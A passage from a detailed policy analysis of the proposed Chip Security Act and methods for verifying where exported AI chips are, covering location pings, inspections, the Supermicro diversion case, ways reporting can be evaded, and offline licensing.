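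The Act could still help indirectly with chips in American data centers. If Commerce required pings, Nvidia would have to put the firmware for them on exported chips, and it might well use the same firmware on chips sold at home. A developer under a stop order could then switch the function on, or the government could seek the authority to require it. If Commerce accepted audits and certificates instead, American data centers would gain nothing they could reuse.

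For this reason, the mechanism Commerce chooses would matter more to an emergency official than whether the act passes. Commerce could choose something as modest as asking cloud companies for a yearly letter.

### What officials can already demand

BIS can already ask where chips are without the act. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department inspect records, issue subpoenas and check on shipments after delivery. When an export needs a license, BIS can refuse the license or attach conditions. CBO notes that an applicant for an AI chip license has no presumption of approval, which gives BIS considerable bargaining power. BIS could make location checks a condition of new licenses now.

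A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for more sales. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, companies now need a license to supply advanced chips for data centers that provide "significant" computing power to customers that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. They also need a license to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, or to transfer them within those countries.

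Buyers and users headquartered in the US can qualify for an exception in the five countries, but the exporter must then report the transaction. BIS should therefore learn about the deal whether the exporter applies for a license or uses the exception. Under this rule, Megaspeed's suppliers could not have relied on its Singapore registration to avoid applying for a license.

BIS (2026) said the rule's purpose is to align the protections on remote access with those on physical shipments. Officials could use the resulting paperwork to help find out who controls a foreign cluster, since it should identify the declared buyer and site and may identify the intended customers. But it describes what the parties said they would do, and the rule does not require any technical measurement of what the chips did afterward.

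Like the act, the rule covers foreign data centers, so neither applies when the developer, the chips and the customers are all American. The executive order that made developers report their largest training runs might have helped, but it is no longer in force. For a domestic stop order, an official would need the developer's consent or some authority outside export law.

The Chip Security Act would add less to these powers than its name suggests. It would set a minimum level of checking for covered exports to any foreign country, including friendly countries where many sales need no license. According to CBO, it would also add a requirement that companies that make, sell or transfer advanced chips without needing a license give Commerce information on request. An official could use that information to trace who bought a group of chips, but it would not by itself show what a developer was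 running on them.

### The case for the bill

The sponsors mainly argue that the government should not lose track of powerful chips after they leave the country. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said exporters need confidence that their chips will not reach the Chinese military. The estimates of smuggling make this a serious argument, though nobody knows how many chips are actually smuggled.

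The bill's sponsors also present it as a way to sell more chips. Its opening findings suggest that better detection could allow more flexible export controls, with larger and faster shipments to more countries. The July draft would have Commerce recommend such changes each year for several years. If a Malaysian company could prove that its chips had stayed where they were, BIS would have less reason to treat every Malaysian buyer as a possible smuggler. That would benefit honest buyers, but the bill does not guarantee it.

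Some supporters have described a stronger bill than the one the committee approved. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), from the advocacy arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, told lawmakers the day before the vote that the bill would require chip manufacturers to use technical measures against smuggling. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said it meant "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Under the committee text, a chip could leave without a tag if Commerce accepted audits instead.

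AI safety groups have a further reason to support the bill. CAIS Action Fund works on catastrophic risks from AI, and Rehman hopes the central record could later support an international agreement to limit AI development. The record would be much more useful if governments started it before they needed it, because an official trying to reconstruct several years of chip sales during an emergency would have to depend on sellers' and resellers' files.

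Rehman supports the bill but objects that the committee text describes the audits as "periodic" without requiring random visits or short notice. An owner who knows when the auditor is coming could move incriminating equipment beforehand, and Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits as well as scheduled ones. Commerce could fix this in its regulations without a change to the bill.

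Companies that sell location technology also have an interest in the outcome. Lucid Computing, a startup that sells software for verifying where AI chips are, would have many more potential customers if Commerce required such checks. These companies may still be right about what their products can do. Outsiders can test the timing of a signed reply, which depends on physics. But Commerce should be slower to accept a vendor's word that its system would withstand an owner determined to cheat.

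Warren wants to go further than export controls. In the hearing transcript that Hendrix published, she said Congress should rein in the "unlimited development" of AI and promised to fight for this in the next session. Such a law might cover domestic training runs, which the Chip Security Act does not.

### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The article also reports Foster's claim that Nvidia's own staff told him chip tracking is feasible.

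The objection had more force against the May 2025 text, which gave companies 180 days to equip their chips for location verification. The committee text gives them a year, accepts audits, and requires only techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. Nvidia has since deployed a service that estimates a chip's location. The argument that companies have no way to comply is therefore no longer plausible.

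The association's word "untested" is still partly right, because no published trial has gone beyond a prototype to a national system with thousands of owners, some of them dishonest. That is a good reason to test the system before relying on it for enforcement, but a weaker reason to oppose a bill that lets Commerce start with something simpler.

Companies also worry about cost. The Congressional Budget Office expects the requirement to provide information to cost private companies less than $214 million a year, the threshold above which Congress treats such a requirement as a major burden. The estimate excludes exporters' spending on the security mechanisms, because the law treats the mechanisms as license conditions, not a mandate.

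CBO estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 each per year, for a total of $12 million from 2026 through 2031. They would write regulations, process licenses, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate does not include a network of landmark servers, which by Avellar and Grunewald's figures would cost more each year than the extra staff. If Commerce chose to verify chips' locations by pinging them from these servers, companies would have to pay for the servers or Congress would have to provide more money. Ten people also could not audit many foreign data centers themselves, so BIS would probably have to rely on private auditors or the companies' own certificates.

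Another concern is that foreign customers will buy other countries' chips if American ones come with monitoring. To address this, the July draft would have Commerce assess foreign competitors every year and, in some circumstances, waive the act's requirements. Before granting a waiver, Commerce would have to try extending US export controls to the competing foreign chips, find that this had not solved the problem, and send Congress a detailed analysis at least seven days in advance. A buyer who wants to train a leading model may have few good substitutes for Nvidia today, but that could change before the stronger mechanisms arrive in 2030.

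Nvidia's position has changed. In 2025 it lobbied, with White House support, to remove a different chip-export measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defense bill. According to Faisal, Senator Jim Banks told Huang at the December 3 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his bill and now claimed to support it. Huang replied that he did not recall the comment. Nvidia has been much more consistent in opposing any feature that would let an outsider switch off its chips.

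### The dispute over backdoors

Critics of chip tracking fear that a location function could become a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer system that bypasses its normal protections. They also fear that foreign buyers will assume it already is one.

China made this fear a commercial problem for Nvidia before Congress had passed any such law. In July 2025, the US government agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. On July 31, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. The regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, but published no technical evidence that the H20 had such a function.

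Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded in a blog post a few days later that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and that they never should. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in access for the authorities that the US government promoted in the 1990s. Researchers found flaws in it, and the project failed. Reber also rejected comparisons with the feature that finds a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls it.

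His argument is strong against kill switches, because foreign intelligence services and criminals would have good reason to look for a secret command that could disable a hospital's or a bank's chips. It is weaker against a ping, because the landmark server receives only a signed reply. The server cannot issue commands or read the customer's data, and the chip's owner can block the exchange.

A bug in the firmware that answers the ping could still let an attacker in, as could a bug in any other function that accepts outside messages. The July draft would require Commerce to consider such new vulnerabilities before recommending stronger mechanisms. Independent researchers could also inspect the code if the manufacturer published it. These precautions would reduce the risk, but each added function would still need to be defended.

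Foreign buyers have better reason to worry that the manufacturer could later issue a firmware update, perhaps on Washington's orders, that adds new abilities to a location function that is harmless today. But Nvidia already controls the firmware on its chips, so a buyer who distrusts the US government that deeply has the same problem without the Chip Security Act. The act would still make the suspicion easier to justify, because an American law would require some form of monitoring.

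The H20 episode is only moderate evidence of how much business this might cost, because Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Its regulators had a reason to discourage H20 purchases whatever they thought of the chip's security. Nvidia also has less to lose in China now. It has stopped selling the H200 there and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, according to Faisal, although it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in its latest quarter. Customers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia are a better test of the objection, and some of them have already had to accept Fleet Intelligence to remain official partners.

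Audits would avoid the technical risk entirely, which may be part of their appeal to the industry, but they would still carry the political risk. When senators moved to put all three measures in the defense bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It objected to the sales bans and equipment restrictions as well as the tracking.

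This hostility would matter most if a stop order had to cover both countries, because Chinese officials would then have to accept readings from chips they have accused of spying, checked by servers that an American company or agency controls. They would be more likely to trust a system if they could examine its code and hardware and help run its landmark servers, but the Chip Security Act would not require Commerce to build such a system.

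## Checking the signals against inspections and records

An official who doubts a chip's report can send an inspector, ask for live video, demand that the owner hand over the chip, or compare the report with other people's records. Inspectors may be fooled even in person. Federal prosecutors in New York allege that smugglers filled a warehouse with fake servers to pass an inspection.

### The Supermicro case

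The Department of Justice alleged in a March 2026 press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, that a Southeast Asian company it calls Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the manufacturer Supermicro in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors say that a logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China, and that at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

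Supermicro's compliance staff audited Company-1 that August. Prosecutors say the defendants had by then set up thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real ones, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. The defendants allegedly reused some of the dummies for a Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December. Surveillance cameras recorded two men preparing the dummies, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers.

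According to the indictment, one defendant also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying. Avellar and Grunewald add that another defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

Ting-Wei Sun, a broker and one of the three men charged, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea confirms part of the case, but not every detail of the indictment. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The company itself is not a defendant, as Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues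 Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes.

### Why inspectors should switch the chips on

An inspector who only counts boxes and reads serial numbers cannot tell whether the chips are real, because a non-working copy can carry a correct serial number. The copy does not have the real chip's key, however, so it cannot sign a fresh random number with that key, as attestation requires. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and attestation from a powered-on chip as confirmation. The H100, H200 and B200 chips named in the indictment all support attestation.

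The inspector would choose a server from the list, watch staff start it, send each GPU a random number and compare the signed answers with the registry. The inspector should disconnect the server from outside networks first, so that a genuine chip somewhere else cannot answer for a fake one.

Testing chips is harder in a warehouse. A server with eight leading GPUs can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the inspector would need a suitable power supply and would probably test only a few machines. But a large stock of boxed chips is itself suspicious, because chips lose value as newer ones come out. If Company-1's servers cost $400,000 each, $2.5 billion would have bought about 6,000 of them, and running them all would take some 60 megawatts before cooling. The price is only a guess, but a power connection close to that size should appear in the local utility's records, which are much harder to fake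 than a lease.

Physical fingerprints could serve as a backup if someone has extracted a chip's key. The method in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small-scale tests. If it also works on thousands of identical chips, inspectors could record fingerprints on one visit and compare them on the next.

### Inspection on site

In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the company first supplies its export license, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors check the staff's credentials when they arrive. They compare a random sample of chips with the list, test that the equipment works, look for signs that someone has moved the labels, and take photographs stamped with the time and place.

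A foreign visit is slow unless BIS already has someone nearby. Staff time is also expensive. At the Congressional Budget Office's average of $240,000 per employee per year, two inspectors cost about $9,000 a week before travel. A visit is the most intrusive check, because outsiders walk through the rooms where a company keeps its most valuable equipment.

Inspectors also need an accurate list of the chips they should find. BIS's license and export records show what a company has received over the years, which may differ from what it has on site now. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, but foreign data centers in a special preapproval program must keep them and report twice a year. Even without a list, inspectors may notice that a building is far too small for the chips its owner has bought.

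BIS could leave much of this work to private auditors, but it has no system for accrediting them. The allegation about a "friendly" auditor is a good reason for BIS to choose the auditors itself.

### Remote video

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already watches nuclear material with fixed cameras in housings that reveal tampering. In a data center, each camera would hold a digital certificate proving which device produced the footage, and each would be in view of another camera. The cameras could run continuously, and inspectors would need access to the building only to set them up. Avellar and Grunewald could not find IAEA-grade cameras on the open market. The best commercial model they found supports certificates, but they could not confirm that it marks its footage with the time and place.

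In a video walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the building while a remote auditor decides where to go and which racks to open. This needs no permanent cameras, costs less than an in-person visit, and could happen within hours if the company cooperated. However, the camera may still show trade secrets.

The main danger in a video inspection is that AI-generated video could replace the real feed as the auditor watches. The auditor can make this harder by asking for unexpected actions, such as holding up a code the auditor has just supplied, but that defense will probably weaken as video generation improves. A dummy server would also look as convincing on video as in person, so the auditor should send random numbers for the chips to sign during the call.

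### Short-notice return

Officials could have a few chips sent to them instead of inspecting them on site. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a registry, and the owners would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office by an established carrier. Staff would check each chip and send it back. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

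Pulling a few chips should not disrupt a data center much. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs in which staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of hardware faults. BIS could also lend the owner a spare while the original was away. The government would have to pay for secure storage and trained staff at each post, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

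An owner might return a copy, or a different chip with the right serial number on it. Staff could catch this by connecting the chip to a test machine and checking its signature. The two-day deadline is a harder problem, because a flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours. An owner may have time to bring back one diverted chip, though not hundreds. Shipping records might show the trip.

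### Inventory software and export documents

Inventory software such as Fleet Intelligence is the fastest and cheapest way to get a list of chips, but it runs on the owner's servers and depends on the owner's honesty.

Checking export documents requires no access to the data center. An auditor takes a random sample of chips and compares the license, the invoice, the carrier's records and the receiving warehouse's log. Software could do much of the matching, so the cost should be modest, but companies may take days to find the documents. People can forge documents, and the records often stop when a foreign reseller takes over. Avellar and Grunewald therefore see the method mainly as a check on direct sales by US companies and their subsidiaries.

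Records kept by people outside the deal are more useful. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap of $3.2 billion is large enough to justify an investigation. Kondi combined Chinese government records with trade and company data to trace university purchases and the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips. Such work can identify an importer nobody had been watching, but it takes too long to show what is in a building today.

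For rented chips, an auditor could examine a cloud company's billing records and job logs and calculate how much computing each customer used. Avellar and Grunewald propose reporting this twice a year. The reports would help an official work out who controlled a cluster, but a customer could split its work among several cloud companies, and the companies would notice only if they shared information.

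### CSET's criteria and simulation

In a 2026 study for CSET, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They divided geolocation into satellite positioning, clues from the network, and pings.

Feldgoise and his colleagues required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, this means that an outsider can confirm the result, the result is precise enough to use, a cheat would have trouble faking it, and officials can get it again later. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and pings currently meet all four criteria. All the other methods fail on security, and some also fail on verifiability or accuracy. He and his colleagues recommend that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the criteria.

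They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modeling what pings and physical inspections would each cost and how many diverted chips each would be expected to detect. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. According to CSET's summary, the best approach would probably be a ping system with a small number of physical inspections.

Simulating many scenarios makes sense because nobody knows how much smuggling there is, and Feldgoise notes that it matters a great deal whether 50 percent or 90 percent of it is hidden. The result is also easy to believe. The most expensive landmark network in Avellar and Grunewald's estimate costs $12.5 million a year, as much as about 52 BIS employees. If each employee made 20 inspections a year, they would make roughly 1,000 in total, while the network could ping every connected chip every day.

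The ten million scenarios are simulated, though, and any such model depends on an assumption about how often a ping would catch a diverted chip, because nobody has measured this across a large fleet with dishonest owners. If the whole range of assumed rates is too optimistic, adding more scenarios will not correct it. The comparison also counts detected chips but leaves out deterrence, and Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

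Cost-effectiveness is also a poor guide in an emergency, because a government that believes a training run is dangerous can afford to fly in a few inspectors and needs to know which reading to believe.

### Where Avellar and Grunewald differ

Avellar and Grunewald rated each method by how reliably it would detect violations by state-linked organizations, companies hiding behind shell firms, or brokers set up to smuggle. They rated a method "high" if all of these actors would find it difficult to evade, "medium" if a sophisticated cheat could evade it, and "low" if a moderately well-resourced one could defeat it alone.

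| Method | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) | Access needed (Avellar and Grunewald) | Meets CSET's four criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Yes |
| Pings to landmark servers | High | Not invasive | Yes |
| Short-notice return | High | Relatively invasive | No (as mail-in inspection) |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | No |
| Video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive | No |
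| Inventory software | Not rated | Not rated | No |
| Export documents | Low | Not invasive | Not among the five kinds |

The clearest disagreement is over having owners send chips in for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method "high", assuming a short deadline and staff who can recognize a swapped label or a copy. The rating is hard to defend without both. The method is also new to export control, so nobody knows how often owners would miss the deadline for innocent reasons.

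CSET's researchers disagree with Avellar and Grunewald about video less than it seems. CSET's researchers were deciding which methods BIS should accept as a company's only proof, so they needed methods that a sophisticated cheat could not defeat. Avellar and Grunewald were choosing methods to combine, and a video call can be useful after a suspicious ping even if BIS should never accept one alone.

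Avellar and Grunewald also weighed costs by judgment instead of modeling them, and they say their ratings are opinions, not test results. Their "high" rating for on-site inspection should probably apply only to inspections that include the precautions they recommend, since the Supermicro indictment describes a serious attempt to fool a weaker inspection.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not need to examine every chip. Suppose a share f of the chips on an owner's list is missing and an inspector picks n chips at random. If the stock is much larger than the sample, the chance of finding at least one gap is

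1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5 percent of the chips are missing, each random pick has a 95 percent chance of landing on a chip that is still there. The chance that this happens 59 times in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent, so a sample of 59 has slightly more than a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. These odds are almost the same whether the owner has 10,000 chips or 100,000.

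| Share missing | Chips missing from a stock of 100,000 | Sample for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 29 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | About 3,000 |

The smallest gap that matters depends on the purpose of the check. An export investigator would care about 1,000 missing chips. A sample of 59 chips might be enough to check one site under a stop order, because 5,000 H100s would need about 19 months to perform 10²⁶ operations. But if 20 sites had each lost 5,000 chips, the missing chips together would equal a frontier cluster.

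The result depends on several assumptions.

The inspector must choose chips individually rather than by server, because smugglers take whole servers. If the inspector picks eight servers at random and checks all 64 chips inside, the sample behaves more like eight picks than 64, and the chance of finding a gap falls to about 34 percent. Checking one chip in each of 59 servers is better.

The inspector must also recognize a fake. If dummies have replaced the missing 5 percent and the inspector spots only half of the dummies examined, the chance of finding one falls to about 78 percent. If the dummies pass every visual check, the chance falls to zero, however large the sample.

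Chips must stay where they are between the time inspectors choose which ones to check and the time they check them. An owner with several days' notice could borrow chips from another site, and inspectors would then count the same chips twice. Inspectors can reduce this risk by waiting until they arrive to name the chips they will check, and by visiting an owner's sites on the same day.

The most serious problem is an incomplete list of chips, because a random sample drawn from the list cannot include chips the owner never declared. In the 1980s, the IAEA concentrated on inspecting declared facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. It later began to consider all the information it had about a country. Chip inspectors would likewise need customs data, power records and intelligence to find undeclared sites.

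If inspectors can't find a listed chip, it may have been replaced rather than diverted. At the replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, a sample of 59 chips from a year-old list would include at least one replaced chip about 23 percent of the time. Inspectors should ask for the repair record before accusing anyone of diversion.

### The order in which to use them

Officials should begin with the registry, because every later check compares something with it. They can build it from licenses, invoices and shipping records, and correct it when those records conflict. Pings can then monitor installed chips continuously. Avellar and Grunewald agree with CSET's researchers that pings should have this role.

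When a chip stops responding or responds too slowly, the official should ask the owner for an explanation and recent inventory records, then arrange a video walkthrough in which the auditor chooses the racks and the chips sign random numbers. If doubts remain, BIS can demand the return of a few chips or send inspectors. If BIS suspects a large diversion, it should start with an unannounced visit, because asking for records would warn the owner. Inspectors would also go first if a stop order named a building they could reach quickly.

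BIS should inspect some sites at random, including sites where every ping looks normal. Otherwise, an owner who had learned to defeat the pings would never see an inspector. These inspections would also provide the first real measurements of how often pings miss a diverted chip.

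## How reporting fails, and how easily it can be switched off

A system that monitors AI chips can fail in four ways. The owner may never enroll a chip, an enrolled chip may stop reporting, a report may be false, or the company that collects the reports may be unable or unwilling to hand them over. Some of these failures are much easier to cause than others. Anyone who administers a server can uninstall Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence from it, but making a distant chip pass a strict distance test requires defeating the chip's security or corrupting the server that times its responses.

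| Failure | Skill and cost | Visible sign | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never enrolled | None beyond buying the chips | None inside the system; perhaps power use, customs data or sales records | Chip registry, and updates for chips already sold |
| Gone silent | An ordinary administrator, at almost no cost | Missing reports, often from many chips at once | A duty to explain silence, a separate power meter, or licenses that run out |
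| False report | Moderate for shifting a location estimate, very high for beating a hard distance limit | Readings that conflict with each other, the registry or an inspection | Strict time limits, protected keys, physical fingerprints |
| Vendor or landmark failure | A management decision, or a skilled break-in | Many owners' readings stop or shift together | Several independent operators |

### Chips that nobody enrolled

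Some chips are too old for the newest reporting functions, and others come from companies that offer no reporting functions. Some never cross a border, so export rules never apply to them. IAPS's implementation document says that its location scheme does not cover chips a country makes for itself or chips rented through the cloud in a permitted country.

New rules shrink this gap more slowly than they seem to. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year, and every new chip from today has a perfect reporting function. After three years, seven eighths of the total would be covered. The other eighth would be all the chips that exist now, except those that had worn out. By the estimate used earlier for Fleet Intelligence's coverage, that is around 22 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 200 clusters of 100,000 H100s. A frontier training run may need a bigger cluster by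 then, but officials could hardly ignore the old chips. O'Gara and colleagues therefore highly value methods that work on chips already in use, and are less hopeful about those that require a new chip design.

Firmware updates could reach some older chips. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, suggested that governments could compel owners to install an update, or make it a condition of the chip's warranty or of favorable treatment for future purchases. A chip could then use attestation to prove that it had the new firmware and would reject older versions. This should work well with companies that want to keep buying chips, but an owner who is hiding a cluster will not install the update, and officials will have to find that cluster through electricity or trade records.

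### Why silence is cheap

An owner can remove NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence agent like any other program, or leave it installed and block its connection. Neither step slows a training run that already has its data. Blocking the connection defeats every kind of remote reporting, however well designed, because the reports have to leave the building.

A few missing reports would not stand out. Suppose a registry lists a million chips, and on an ordinary day one in 200 is out of contact because of repairs, moves or network faults. Officials would see 5,000 silent chips every day even if nobody cheated. An owner could hide a few hundred more among them, but officials would notice if 100,000 went silent in the same hour.

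Outsiders can also interrupt reporting by flooding the landmark servers with traffic until they cannot answer. The IAPS implementation document recommends spreading landmarks across many providers and repeating the measurements, since most such attacks last only hours. A gap of a few hours is a nuisance for export enforcement, but it could cover the most important hours of a stop order.

A rule can discourage gaps in reporting by requiring the owner to explain them promptly and treating a missing explanation as grounds for a visit. A power meter the owner does not control would help more, because it could show whether a building that had stopped reporting was still drawing the power of a working cluster.

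How much this matters depends on who is cheating. In their 2024 paper for IAPS, Brass and Aarne borrow a three-level classification. Some owners, such as large American technology companies, would spend little on cheating and dread being caught. A shell company might spend a lot but would still want to stay hidden. A hostile state might spend a great deal and not care who knew. The hostile state has no reason to pay for an elaborate deception when it can cut the connection. The shell company has a harder task, because it needs its chips to keep reporting and to look normal.

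### Why false nearness is hard

When a chip's response time sets a hard limit on how far away it can be, adding delay can only raise that limit. A chip in Shenzhen that was supposed to be in Johor could not answer a landmark in Singapore quickly enough to rule out China, however its owner adjusted the timing. To pass the check, the owner would need a false answer from somewhere closer, which requires a compromised key, chip or landmark.

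Someone hiding a chip near a border can still benefit from slowing its replies. If a chip that is supposed to be in Gdansk is actually about 100 km away in Kaliningrad, a little extra delay could leave officials unable to tell which city it is in. O'Gara and colleagues recommend treating a chip as possibly being in a forbidden place unless the measurement rules that out. This defeats the tactic but produces more false alarms, so officials should respond to a failed test by asking for more evidence rather than imposing a penalty.

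Location estimates based on normal internet behavior are easier to manipulate. In the experiment that moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, the added delay had a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. An owner could also speed up replies by renting "dark fiber", an unused strand in an existing cable. Brass and Aarne put the rent at roughly $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or $7,800 to $117,000 a month between Kaliningrad and Gdansk. The IAPS implementation document says such attacks would take significant resources and specialized knowledge, but Brass and Aarne, in the other IAPS document, think a determined company could manage them without much trouble and might already have the fiber. Their estimate supports this view, since even the highest rent is small compared with the cost of a large cluster.

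Brass and Aarne found no published calculations of how far such a line could move an estimate, because earlier researchers had mostly assumed that cheats would not have private networks.

A registry makes a chip's location harder to fake by any method, because the false location has to match the registered one. Someone running chips in South Africa that are registered in Canada would have to add so much delay that the result would itself be suspicious. In practice, a cheat would need to obtain many chips registered within a few hundred kilometers of their real location.

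Beating the hard limit usually requires attacking the chip's secret key, since a copied key would let another device answer in the chip's place. Researchers with physical access to a machine have broken some trusted-hardware protections. But each chip has its own key, so if an attack takes one specialist a day per chip, 20 specialists would need nearly 14 years to attack 100,000 chips. A faster attack that worked on every chip of a model would be far more dangerous. In either case, an inspector could expose the substitution by testing the chips in the building where they are reported to be.

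Reports about use are much easier to fake than reports about distance. No law of physics limits the utilization figure someone can report, and in Fleet Intelligence the owner's computer handles that figure before Nvidia receives it.

Brass and Aarne compare an imperfect location check to a spam filter, which is worth having even though some spam gets through. The argument is fair for export enforcement, where there are many smugglers and some are careless. It is weaker for a stop order, which may apply to a single well-funded developer.

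### When the vendor or landmark operator fails

People other than the chips' owners can also interrupt or corrupt the readings. Everything in Fleet Intelligence passes through Nvidia's portal, so an outage or a refusal at Nvidia could cut off an official's access to every enrolled chip at once. Refusing takes no technical skill, and there are several ways it could happen. A company might want a court order before it cooperates, or a foreign government might forbid a local company to run landmarks for the United States.

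Breaking into the system takes more skill than switching off reporting, but it can do more damage because the readings keep arriving and look normal. Brass and Aarne cite a 2021 study in which manipulating a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km. An attacker could also steal the key the vendor uses to sign firmware, or persuade an employee to add a flaw. Petrie points out that altered firmware would then pass the chip's signature check.

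The best sign of trouble at this level is that readings from unrelated owners stop or shift at the same time. The system in the IAPS implementation document tolerates a minority of bad landmarks, and it could also have landmarks use attestation to prove that they are running the right software. Using several operators in different countries would help with both refusals and break-ins. A government could also keep its own copy of the information needed to check chips' signatures, so that it would not have to ask Nvidia during an emergency.

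### Software, firmware or dedicated hardware

An owner's ability to remove or alter a reporting function depends largely on where it runs.

| Placement | What removing or altering it takes | Can it reach chips already sold? | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the server | Administrator rights | Yes | Available now |
| Firmware on the chip | A flaw, the vendor's signing key or a physical attack | Sometimes, through an update | About a year |
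| Dedicated circuits in the chip | Altering a great many circuits in each chip | No | Two to four years |

(The times for firmware and hardware come from Petrie's 2024 paper and concern a licensing function, which is more demanding than simple reporting.)

Firmware is harder to tamper with because many chips run only code that the manufacturer has signed and can block a return to an older version. According to Petrie, Nvidia's public documents imply that the H100 has both protections. But if Nvidia mistakenly signed a faulty version, an owner who had it could keep using it indefinitely unless something made them install the fix.

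Dedicated circuits could resist even an owner with a laboratory, but they take a long time to introduce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that security is especially difficult when the same chip does the work and checks it. Strengthening the check may mean delaying or redesigning the whole product, which costs the manufacturer sales. Hardware-security academics interviewed for the paper said chip companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to attack their products. The paper gives this as a reason to add checks on separate devices, which inspectors could replace or improve without waiting for a new generation of AI chips.

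Better placement of the reporting circuit makes its reports harder to falsify, but an owner can stop reports from even a perfectly secure circuit by disconnecting the building.

### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a chip stops working unless its permission is renewed at intervals, so its owner gains nothing by preventing it from reporting. Companies already sell something similar. Intel On Demand, for example, requires customers to buy licenses to unlock certain functions of their processors.

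In Petrie's 2024 design, a license is a small file that specifies an amount of permitted work, the one chip it applies to and a serial number. The regulator signs each license. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the license is for that chip and is unused, and then counts down the permitted work as it runs. When the count reaches zero, the chip looks for another license and halts if it finds none. The owner can load licenses from a storage device, so the chip never has to be online.

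Petrie measures work in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. His example license allows 10¹⁵ of them. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for an H100, it would last

10¹⁵ / (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 590,000 seconds,

or a little under a week. If a regulator stopped issuing licenses just after renewing them all, the cluster of 100,000 chips used as an example earlier could still perform almost 5 × 10²⁵ operations, about half of a 10²⁶ run. Daily licenses would cut this to about 7 × 10²⁴.

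Existing chips may not be able to support daily licenses. The most secure way to record a used license is to burn a fuse inside the chip, and Petrie guesses that chips have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. With 100 fuses and a working life of five years, each license would have to last about 18 days, long enough for the same cluster to finish the whole run. Alternatively, the chip could create a random number and send it to the regulator to sign, which uses no fuses but makes the system more complicated.

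Owners could also save up licenses for the day the regulator stops issuing them. A developer with three months of saved licenses could ignore a stop order for three months. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that chips prove they have used their old licenses before getting more.

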